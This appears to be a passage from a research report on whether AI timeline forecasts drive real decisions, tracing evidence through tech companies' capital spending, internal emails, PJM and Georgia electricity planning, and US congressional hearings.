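Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle provide most of the money for the buildout. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023 and has risen steeply since.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
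| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The 2026 plans for the first four companies come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies what the companies told investors up to the end of October. The other figures come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which was finished in June. The totals are approximate because Microsoft and Oracle have fiscal years that end mid-year, companies treat leased equipment differently, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses and robots.

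No company had issued formal guidance for 2027 by June, so Wachter and Wachter built their estimates from contracts, leases and revenue targets. In October Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the first four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together, close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter's estimates imply for the same four.

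### Orders, rivals and superintelligence

Amazon justifies its spending mainly by pointing to customer demand. Before the company's October results, chief executive Andy Jassy said that capacity at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). On the October earnings call, he said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS had $578 billion of signed but unfulfilled orders, according to a Chinese report on the call (鲍 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is about three years of revenue at AWS's current annual rate of $184 billion (Amazon 2026).

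Alphabet gives similar reasons. On its October 2025 call, it attributed its investment to demand from cloud customers and to growth opportunities across the company. Fitzgerald counted how often each company said "superintelligence" on its October 2026 call and found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet used the word.

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said there was "a range of timelines" for superintelligence, from a few years to seven or longer. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases. He did not name any forecaster. This is the clearest example among the five companies of a chief executive giving AI timelines as a reason for spending. Timelines therefore reach at least the second rung of the ladder, citation, and probably the third, use in a decision.

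He also explained what Meta would do if the optimists were wrong. It would use the extra computing power to improve its advertising and recommendations, perhaps rent some out, and in the worst case build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had. With these fallbacks, the decision to invest depends only loosely on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra capacity earns $100 billion if superintelligence comes early and loses $10 billion if it comes late. Building is then profitable on average if the chance of an early arrival is above about 9 percent. A forecast that lowered Meta's estimate of that chance from 40 to 20 percent would not change the decision, but one that lowered it to 5 percent would stop the project.

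The difference between Amazon's language and Meta's probably reflects their businesses as much as their beliefs. Amazon rents out computing power and can cite customer orders. In 2025 Meta used nearly all of its computing power itself, so it had no such orders to show investors and had to describe what it hoped to build. By summer 2026 it had begun selling access to its models. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg still spoke of "personal superintelligence", but said Meta was investing to meet growing use of its AI products and was receiving offers for its computing power well above what it had paid.

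Fear of falling behind appears in both kinds of explanation. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Zuckerberg said in October 2025, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Three months later, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2026) described Meta as racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had overtaken its own. A company in that position behaves like the "trackers" in the earlier model and mainly needs to forecast its rivals' spending.

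Some of the increase comes from higher prices. In April, Meta (2026) attributed its spending outlook mainly to higher component prices. A company that pays more for the same number of memory chips reports higher capital expenditure even if it has not become more optimistic.

Executives choose their words on these calls to reassure shareholders, who have reason to worry. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, and its shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading the day it reported this. Meta's revenue grew by 26 percent in a year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), while its capital expenditure grew by 80 percent. Signed orders are a more reassuring explanation for the spending than a belief about 2030, so the absence of such beliefs from Amazon's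 calls is only weak evidence that its managers don't hold them.

A broader study of earnings calls also suggests that optimism alone does not lead companies to build. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) counted positive and negative words in sentences about AI on the calls of US public companies. By late 2025, almost a quarter of the companies counted as positive about AI, and they accounted for all the growth in capital expenditure since early 2024. The very largest of them, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth in 2025. Smaller companies that were positive about AI barely raised their investment and presumably rented the computing power they needed. The study can't show that optimism caused even the largest companies' spending, because a company that has just bought $20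 billion of servers has good reason to sound positive about AI.

### Whose forecasts are in the order books

An order for computing power several years ahead is a kind of forecast, and a few AI developers placed many of the largest of these orders. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted business it had not yet delivered, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. That is about $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's own chips.

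Oracle is building to meet signed orders, but OpenAI can pay for its orders only if its revenue grows many times over or investors keep funding it. Taboga notes that OpenAI's investors include Amazon and Microsoft, and that Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic. Part of the demand these cloud companies cite therefore depends on their own money.

Amazon also makes its own forecasts. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years. Reaching that in five years would require growth of 40 percent a year, while reaching it in ten would require about 18 percent. Even the slower path assumes that customers will want far more than they have ordered. But neither that path nor buying most of the equipment requires a view about AGI. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in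 the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. A server bought in late 2026 therefore has to earn back its cost by about 2032.

These forecasts clearly guide spending, but publishing them changes little, unlike the forecasts that critics worry about. If Jassy had kept the 40 percent figure private, Amazon would presumably have ordered the same chips, so publishing it mainly affected shareholders. OpenAI's internal revenue projections likewise matter a great deal to Oracle because OpenAI signed contracts based on them, and they would have mattered as much if no newspaper had printed them.

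Outside financial analysts' forecasts mostly lagged behind the spending. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reported in December that analysts had consistently underestimated AI capital expenditure. Within two months, four companies alone were planning to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Companies that keep exceeding analysts' forecasts are evidently not using them as targets, though a forecast can be too low and still influence spending.

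### What Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in private

Internal emails are better evidence of motives than earnings calls, because their writers seldom expect shareholders to read them. One of the most useful became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". Six weeks later Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

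In his email, Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were competing to build programs that played games. He changed his mind when the same laboratories used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model whose design was public, because its computers were inadequate. Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in large-scale machine learning and said he was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and said it explained why he wanted to do this.

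In process-tracing terms, the email is close to a smoking gun for the influence of rivalry and Microsoft's own engineering experience. Scott changed his mind because of what Google had already built and what Microsoft had failed to build, which is news about current capabilities. The visible text cites no published timeline or compute trend, but long passages remain blacked out. Nadella's reply also suggests that he already favored the deal. If so, the email helped to justify the deal rather than to change Nadella's mind.

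Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, led to an earlier set of records becoming public. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI's 2024 reply to the suit, the organization's leaders started calculating in early 2017 how much computing power AGI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. They then began discussing a for-profit company with Musk. In a 2017 email, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that researchers could now join hundreds of processors to run a single large experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before. He cited OpenAI's own work on the video game Dota 2 as an example. When OpenAI's program beat a top professional at a one-on-one version of the game that August, Musk called it "the triggering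 event" for the next step.

Here, OpenAI's own compute projection, based on its own experiments, seems to have changed a funding decision. The best-known published analyses came out too late to explain it. OpenAI's analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months came out in May 2018, after the talks with Musk had collapsed. Its paper on scaling laws for language models appeared in January 2020, six months after Microsoft's investment, although people at both companies may have seen earlier results in private.

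Google was the other constant concern. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering compared with Google without a dramatic change in resources, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Independent thinkers probably had more influence on OpenAI's founding than on its later budgets. The year before OpenAI began, Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If Bostrom's book helped persuade Musk to fund OpenAI, and ChatGPT set off the spending boom, then Bostrom contributed indirectly to the buildout. But Musk had also invested in DeepMind and knew its founders, so the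 book may not have been his only influence. Google was also already working on language models, so without OpenAI the boom might have come somewhat later.

Both sides in the lawsuit selected emails that supported their case, and OpenAI wrote its account of 2017 seven years later. There may be messages about outside forecasts that neither side had a reason to publish.

### Two times when expectations fell

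If published forecasts drive capital spending, companies should spend less when influential forecasts become more cautious. Forecasts became more cautious at least twice in 2025. In January, DeepSeek's cheap R1 model led investors to expect lower demand for chips. Later in the year, several well-known forecasters lengthened their AI timelines. The table shows three companies' spending plans, in billions of dollars, through both episodes.

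| Company | Plan for 2025, early 2025 | Plan for 2025, October 2025 | First plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 75 | 91–93 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | about 100 | about 125 | 200 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 70–72 | 115–135 |

Meta announced its plan on January 24, after R1's release but before the crash in Nvidia's shares, and kept to it on its earnings call five days later. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in the first week of February, while the industry was discussing DeepSeek. Alphabet planned to spend over 40 percent more than it had in 2024. Microsoft repeated its plan to spend about $80 billion in the year to June. Nadella argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it, as the economist William Stanley Jevons had observed of coal in the nineteenth century.

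Companies could hardly cancel existing chip orders within two weeks, so the early plans are a weak test. The increases over the rest of 2025 are stronger evidence because companies had months to reconsider by then. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not decline in the 18 months after R1, even as people used cheap open-weight models much more. The most plausible sign of a cutback came in February 2025, when TD Cowen analysts reported that Microsoft had canceled some US data center leases. The cancellations may have had more to do with OpenAI moving work to other suppliers, and Microsoft did not lower its spending plan.

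Companies therefore did not act on the stock market's forecast of lower chip demand. Unlike investors, they could see their own queues of customers. But R1 was also news about what AI models could do, and a company that expected cheap reasoning models to attract more users had a good reason to build more. The episode is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a gloomy forecast that came without a new model.

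The change in timelines is a better test of that. Over the rest of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his median date for AGI. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI agents able to work like employees were about a decade away. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta should build for the most optimistic cases.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on the same call that the company was only beginning its budget for 2026, so old commitments cannot explain all of the spending that followed. Meta's first plan for 2026 was 60 to 88 percent above what it spent in 2025, and all four of the largest spenders planned large increases. Investment rose while independent forecasters' published dates moved later, so those dates cannot have been its main cause.

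Weaker versions of the claim could still be true. Forecasters had shifted their medians by a couple of years but still saw a substantial chance of early AGI. A company that builds as insurance against that chance, as Zuckerberg described, would have little reason to change its plans. Short timelines may also increase spending without longer ones reducing it. The short timelines of 2023 and 2024 could have persuaded executives to enter the AI race, and orders and competition could then have kept them in it. To test this, researchers would need board papers from those years, before the order books filled up.

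Supply delays can also lower planned spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft forecast strong cloud growth in the same results. A researcher who saw only the lower spending figure might have mistaken it for a loss of confidence.

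### What the spending implies about beliefs

Wachter and Wachter inferred what executives expect from what their companies spend, rather than asking them. They assumed that a company keeps investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Under this assumption, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to how productive it thinks that capital is, so a surge in spending shows how far that estimate has risen.

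They treated the five companies' 2022 spending of $155 billion as just enough to replace equipment that wears out at 25 percent a year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent $2,452 billion, if the estimates for the last two years are right. The implied productivity multiple is

(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The companies are acting as if AI capital had become about 2.7 times as productive. That increase would raise the stock of AI capital they want to about $1,670 billion. Four years of spending would then cover $155 billion to replace worn-out equipment in the first year, about $1,250 billion to replace it over the next three years, and about $1,050 billion for expansion.

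Much of this multiple depends on spending that hasn't happened yet, since 2027 alone accounts for 44 percent of the total. If 2027 spending only matched the $755 billion the paper forecasts for 2026, the multiple would be about 2.4. It also varies by company, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a much smaller base.

Wachter and Wachter say that the multiple describes what managers believe, and that the managers may be wrong. They compare a possible AI bubble to the fiber boom of the late 1990s. They also cite the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that companies in a winner-take-all race spend more than is best for them as a group. Companies such as Amazon and Meta may each be investing as though they will win a large share of a market that cannot give all of them what they expect.

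The method also cannot show where the beliefs came from. The formula uses spending, the starting stock of capital and the rate of wear, but not forecasts or capability news. It would give 2.7 whether managers had studied METR's chart or had never heard of it and had only seen customers waiting for chips. In the terms of the earlier regression, Wachter and Wachter infer an expectation from observed investment, I, but measuring influence requires knowing how much F and K each contributed to that expectation.

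The economists Wachter and Wachter use outside forecasts in the paper to support their own assumption about what might happen after 2027. They assume a 50 percent chance of another productivity jump in each of two years, citing the wide disagreement among Metaculus users and surveyed AI researchers. Under this assumption, extra economic growth by 2030 ranges from 5 percent with no further jump to 58 percent with two. The 58 percent figure is therefore the economists' scenario, not the expectation of Amazon or the other companies.

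Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a bolder forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners. Wachter and Wachter valued this at $52 trillion of extra output a year, which would require the AI sector to grow 22-fold beyond the level they calculate for 2027. That would take roughly three more jumps of the same size. The five companies' spending is consistent with a belief in very useful AI that falls far short of Amodei's vision. However, shortages of chips and power might also be keeping companies that share his vision from spending more.

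### Borrowing against expected profits

For most of the boom, these companies could pay for data centers from their profits, so their managers' beliefs mattered more than their lenders' beliefs. That is changing. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $62 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, although it still held slightly more than that in cash and securities. Meta has also arranged to own only 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and to lease the buildings once they are ready.

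In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). Its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. The report also said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Reuters reported that the five largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, more than a third of their planned capital expenditure.

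Forecasts can also affect the buildout through debt, because a lender who becomes more pessimistic can raise the interest rate or refuse to lend, even if the borrower remains confident. This risk is greatest for companies with little spare cash. Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing program in February 2026 to pay for its next year of building, and its lenders are relying heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay. Their main concern is whether OpenAI's revenue will grow fast enough, and they are more likely to judge that from its accounts and contracts than from Kokotajlo's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Amazon and Microsoft can repay their bonds from other large businesses, so a lender could finance their data centers even while expecting AI to disappoint.

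## Electricity demand forecasts and the power system

Forecasts affect spending most directly in electricity planning. New power plants and lines take years to build, so planners have to commit money before the demand exists, and in many places a formula determines how much they buy from the official load forecast. An analyst can therefore calculate what the purchases would be under a different forecast, which nobody outside Meta can do for Meta's capital budget.

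PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, serving about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) expected peak summer demand to grow from about 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 gigawatts in 2036. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

### From a request to a bill

Data center developers request power from the local utility, and each July PJM asks utilities about large new customers that its statistical models would miss, since those models rely on data such as weather, employment and household numbers. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) describes how PJM used the answers in its 2026 forecast. PJM counted a project as "firm" only if it had an electric service obligation or a construction commitment, and only firm projects could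 affect the capacity auctions. It also assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its stated capacity, unless the utility could support a different figure. Under these assumptions, a firm 1,000 MW campus would add 700 MW to the forecast, spread over three years or more.

PJM then calculates how much generating capacity it needs by multiplying the forecast peak by a ratio called the forecast pool requirement, according to its auction documents. Power Magazine gives the ratio as 0.9401 for the year starting in June 2028. The ratio is below one because PJM wants about 20.6 percent more capacity than the peak but counts the average plant at only about 78 percent of its full output, to allow for breakdowns and bad weather. The 700 MW campus therefore adds about 658 MW to the requirement.

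In the auction, plant owners offer to be available in a future year, and PJM pays every successful seller in an area the same price, up to a cap. These payments are in addition to what the plants earn for the electricity they generate. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW for 2028/29, 6,831 MW short of its requirement. The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion over the year. Four auctions earlier, the price had been $28.92, according to the New Jersey regulator's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

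Companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay this bill and pass it on to their customers. Utility Dive quotes an industry estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

### The auctions without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has recalculated four auctions with data centers removed from the load forecast. The dollar figures in the table come mainly from its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and the megawatts from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Existing load is the monitor's figure for all data centers minus its figure for growth beyond those already running.

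| Delivery year | Actual cost, $ billions | Cost without data centers, $ billions | Existing data center load, MW | Further load in the forecast, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 3,273 | 4,654 |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 4,101 | 7,892 |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 4,053 | 13,018 |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 5,034 | 16,436 |

Across the four auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total cost. Most of this was for data centers that had not yet been built. Utility Dive reports that unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion difference in the 2027/28 auction. Over the first three auctions, they accounted for $21.3 billion of $23.1 billion.

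This split doesn't depend much on which group the analyst removes first. Removing only the existing data centers from the 2027/28 auction would have lowered the requirement by about 3,750 MW. PJM was more than 6,500 MW short, so it would still have been short, and the price would probably have stayed at or near the cap.

When supply is as short as it was in PJM's auction for 2028/29, a moderate change in the forecast barely affects the price, but a large one can change what customers pay by billions of dollars. To end the shortage, PJM would have had to lower its forecast peak by about 7,300 MW. If a third of the unbuilt data centers in the forecast were never going to be built, removing them would have lowered the peak by only about 5,500 MW, and customers would have paid nearly the same price. PJM had already cut its forecast for 2028 by 4,414 MW in January, and the auction still cleared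 at the cap.

The cap is also why the amount attributed to data centers fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion while their forecast load almost tripled. It held down the actual cost while the cost without data centers kept rising, so the difference between the two shrank. The monitor estimates that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion without the cap.

Data centers were not the only cause of the price rise. The 2024/25 auction cost about $2.2 billion, so even without data centers the bill would have more than doubled the next year. In *Full of Cold Air*, the energy analysts Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame errors in PJM's model of how much reserve it needs, which they estimate cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells a competing model of the grid, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. Still, their estimate and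 the one for data centers could both be roughly right, because in a tight market either a lower reserve requirement or fewer data centers would bring the price down. For the same reason, the two sums can't be added together.

The reruns have two limits as measures of a forecast's influence. They keep the sellers' offers fixed, although some owners would probably have retired old plants if they had expected lower prices, which would have pushed the price back up. They also remove every data center, including those already drawing power, so they measure what data centers cost other customers. A rerun using a more realistic alternative, such as a forecast with stricter vetting, would probably show a much smaller difference.

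So far, higher prices have not attracted enough new power plants to meet PJM's requirement. The price has been around ten times its 2024/25 level in every auction since, yet the shortage was slightly larger in the 2028/29 auction than in the one before. The New Jersey investigation found that investors were reluctant to build partly because nobody knew how much electricity data centers would need. The load forecast still reaches the fourth rung of the ladder, because it changed how much customers will pay.

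PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" purchase to fill its capacity shortfall, citing data center growth that could reach 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). If the purchase leads to long contracts for new plants, the forecast will have much more effect on what gets built.

### Requests that may never become data centers

A developer choosing between sites may ask several utilities to power the same data center, and may do so before it has land, tenants or financing. A utility that counts every request will forecast far too much demand. Utility Dive reported that utilities expected 90 gigawatts of additional data center load nationwide by 2030, while the consultancy Grid Strategies thought market evidence supported about 65.

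Even vetted lists can shrink quickly. Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM's territory, had 18 gigawatts of "high probability" projects at the end of 2025 but only 11 by July 30, 2026, according to *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). The office, which represents the state's household electricity customers, had earlier warned that those customers could end up paying for plants and lines built for data centers that fail (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2025).

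PJM's rule about firm projects was one response to the problem and contributed to the January cut, along with new forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy. According to Utility Dive, PJM's staff also suggested that utilities ask developers about duplicate requests and that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to use. A deposit is useful evidence that a customer is serious, because a speculator would have to commit money to post one.

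Demand so far doesn't suggest that PJM's short-term forecasts are inflated. In its May accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared large loads in July 2025 with the forecast it had published that January. In the four utility zones with measurements, the forecasts totaled 7,566 MW and the observed peaks totaled 8,167 MW, about 8 percent more. But a forecast made six months ahead mostly covers buildings already standing. The auctions depend on forecasts made two or more years ahead, when many projects are still only plans, and the forecasts for 2028 can't be checked yet.

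Total electricity use gives a rougher check. PJM's average hourly load grew by 2.2 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026), while PJM expects energy use to grow by an average of 5.3 percent a year over the next decade. The 2.2 percent figure depends a good deal on the weather, and the forecast could still come true if growth speeds up.

The next auction, for 2029/30, could provide a cleaner measurement. PJM scheduled it for December 2026 using its January forecast, though a new and possibly lower forecast was due about two months after the auction. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to delay the auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. If PJM uses the old forecast and then publishes a lower one, an analyst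 could rerun the auction with the new figures in place of the old ones.

The forecast may also be partly self-defeating. The Maryland office said local approval for data centers was becoming harder to get. One plausible reason is that residents object to higher bills. If so, expected demand raised prices, and the higher prices contributed to opposition to the data centers that were expected to create that demand.

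The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recommends removing all forecast data center load from the main auctions in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026). New data centers would instead sign 15-year contracts with new power plants, either directly or through a separate auction in which each developer states how much capacity it wants. Developers would then bear the cost of overestimating their demand, and duplicate requests would become very expensive.

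### New gas plants in Georgia

Utilities outside markets like PJM's often build their own plants, and a state regulator decides whether customers must pay for them. Georgia Power's January 2022 plan implied demand growth of less than 400 MW by the winter of 2030–31. In October 2023 the company raised that figure to 6,600 MW, mainly because of data centers and factories, and asked the Georgia Public Service Commission for more capacity. The commission agreed in April 2024, allowing three new gas turbines at Plant Yates, southwest of Atlanta.

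The timing here is strong evidence that the load forecast changed the decision, because the company had not planned on those turbines before it revised the forecast. But between the two forecasts, ChatGPT came out and developers began asking for far more power. The regulator learned of this change through the revised forecast, but would have had to respond to it somehow in any case.

The commission wanted evidence that the customers were real, so it required Georgia Power to file quarterly reports on its large prospective customers, including how many had signed contracts and how many had dropped out. In January 2025 it also let the company impose stricter contract terms on customers using more than 100 MW, so that those customers would cover more of the cost of serving them.

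In 2025 Georgia Power asked for about 10,000 MW more, again mostly to serve data centers, with part of it coming from new gas plants. The commission's staff at first supported only about a third of that without conditions, because they considered the rest of the growth too uncertain. The staff later settled with the company, and the commission approved almost the full amount that December. In return, Georgia Power pledged that revenue from large customers would put downward pressure of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill. The pledge partly protects households if the forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show that the demand will come. Georgia Power also has a reason to prefer a high forecast, because a regulated utility earns a profit on the plants it builds.

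### The claim of 1999

Forecasters have overestimated computing's demand for electricity before. In "Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming," published in Forbes in May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8 percent of American electricity. They called it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Later work at the laboratory estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment used roughly 3 percent of American electricity. By 2010 data centers used about 2 percent, and total electricity sales in 2019 were close to those of 2007, because computers and most other equipment had become more efficient.

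Investment banks and power companies repeated the claim, and around the same time developers built far more gas plants than the country needed. Several of the developers went bankrupt. It is unclear how much Huber and Mills contributed to the overbuilding, because developers had plenty of other reasons to build. States were opening their electricity markets to competition, gas was cheap and power prices had spiked.

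The mistake began with mismeasuring how much electricity computing already used. Planners can now check this much more easily because utilities meter large data centers, but future efficiency is still as hard to predict. Lawrence Berkeley now estimates that data centers could use as much as 12 percent of American electricity by 2028. Huber and Mills were right that computing would eventually strain the grid, but a power company that had built enough capacity to meet their forecast would have waited two decades for the demand.

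### Where AI forecasts could enter

PJM bases its forecast of electricity demand largely on how much power customers request, and those requests follow from the spending plans of companies such as Amazon and Meta. AI timelines can influence the forecast indirectly if they lead companies to request more power. Rerunning an auction can't detect this influence because the calculation starts from the requests.

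Trend data on AI could also enter electricity demand forecasts through top-down estimates. PJM's planners considered national projections as a top-down estimate alongside the utilities' requests. The consultants Stover and Patria (2026) prepared an independent data center forecast for PJM that combines information on individual projects with a top-down view of the market. A top-down estimate could draw on measurements of chip sales or computing power, such as those Epoch AI collects.

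Epoch AI's data has already reached the power industry through a joint report, published in August 2025 with the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. The report extended trends in training compute and chip efficiency to estimate that the largest training runs could each draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030, and that AI in the United States could need more than 50 gigawatts in total. Planners at the institute's member organizations are an obvious audience for these estimates. To show that the estimates influenced a plan, a researcher would need to find them in the plan's working papers and then recompute the load forecast without them.

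A national trend would probably have little effect on PJM's capacity auctions under the 2026 rules. Only firm projects can affect the amount of capacity PJM buys, so the trend could lead planners to discount those projects less, but it could not add a data center that nobody had committed to. It could have more influence on forecasts for the 2030s, where PJM includes less certain projects at a reduced value. Planners use those forecasts to help decide which transmission lines to build.

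## AI forecasts in legislative hearings, bills and lawsuits

Congressional committees publish hearing transcripts and members publish their bills, so an analyst may be able to trace a date or threshold from a forecast through testimony to the text of a bill. Because Congress doesn't vote by formula, the analyst can't remove the forecast and recalculate the result, as is possible with grid operators' purchases of generating capacity.

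### The House China committee, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a 100-minute hearing on why American AI must lead. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, credited the members with an awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". But nobody mentioned *AI 2027*, METR or Epoch AI, according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

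Four of the 14 members who spoke used the term AGI or superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, illustrated AGI with a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix*. Ritchie Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Neal Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world", and Jill Tokuda asked whether a government could lose control of its own AI. A fifth member, Nathaniel Moran, asked about AI systems that conduct their own research, which is how progress speeds up in *AI 2027*.

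The dates came from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. He used this forecast to support several policies. He said the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and that Congress should leave states free to regulate AI if it had no federal framework, because there was so little time to act. The hearing's clearest example of a deadline based on a forecast came when Ro Khanna asked by when the government needed agreed tests for dangerous models. Clark said ideally within a year, so that the tests would exist before powerful AI did.

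No member asked how Clark had arrived at the date. Another witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, had warned that AI's development was difficult or impossible to predict. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive before anyone was ready, but did not say whose forecasts he meant.

Clark's date fails the hoop test for influence by *AI 2027*, because Anthropic had given the same date and the same 50 gigawatts in a submission to the White House in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out. Congress was hearing the forecast of a company that wanted more electricity and tighter limits on chip sales to its Chinese rivals. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied an earlier series of Senate hearings, from 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented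 the technology industry. At one of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz reported hearing almost no mention of catastrophic risk at a Senate hearing in May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* was published. That hearing is hard to compare with the one in June, because a different committee held it and invited different witnesses. Even in June, he wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, most of the talk was about beating China.

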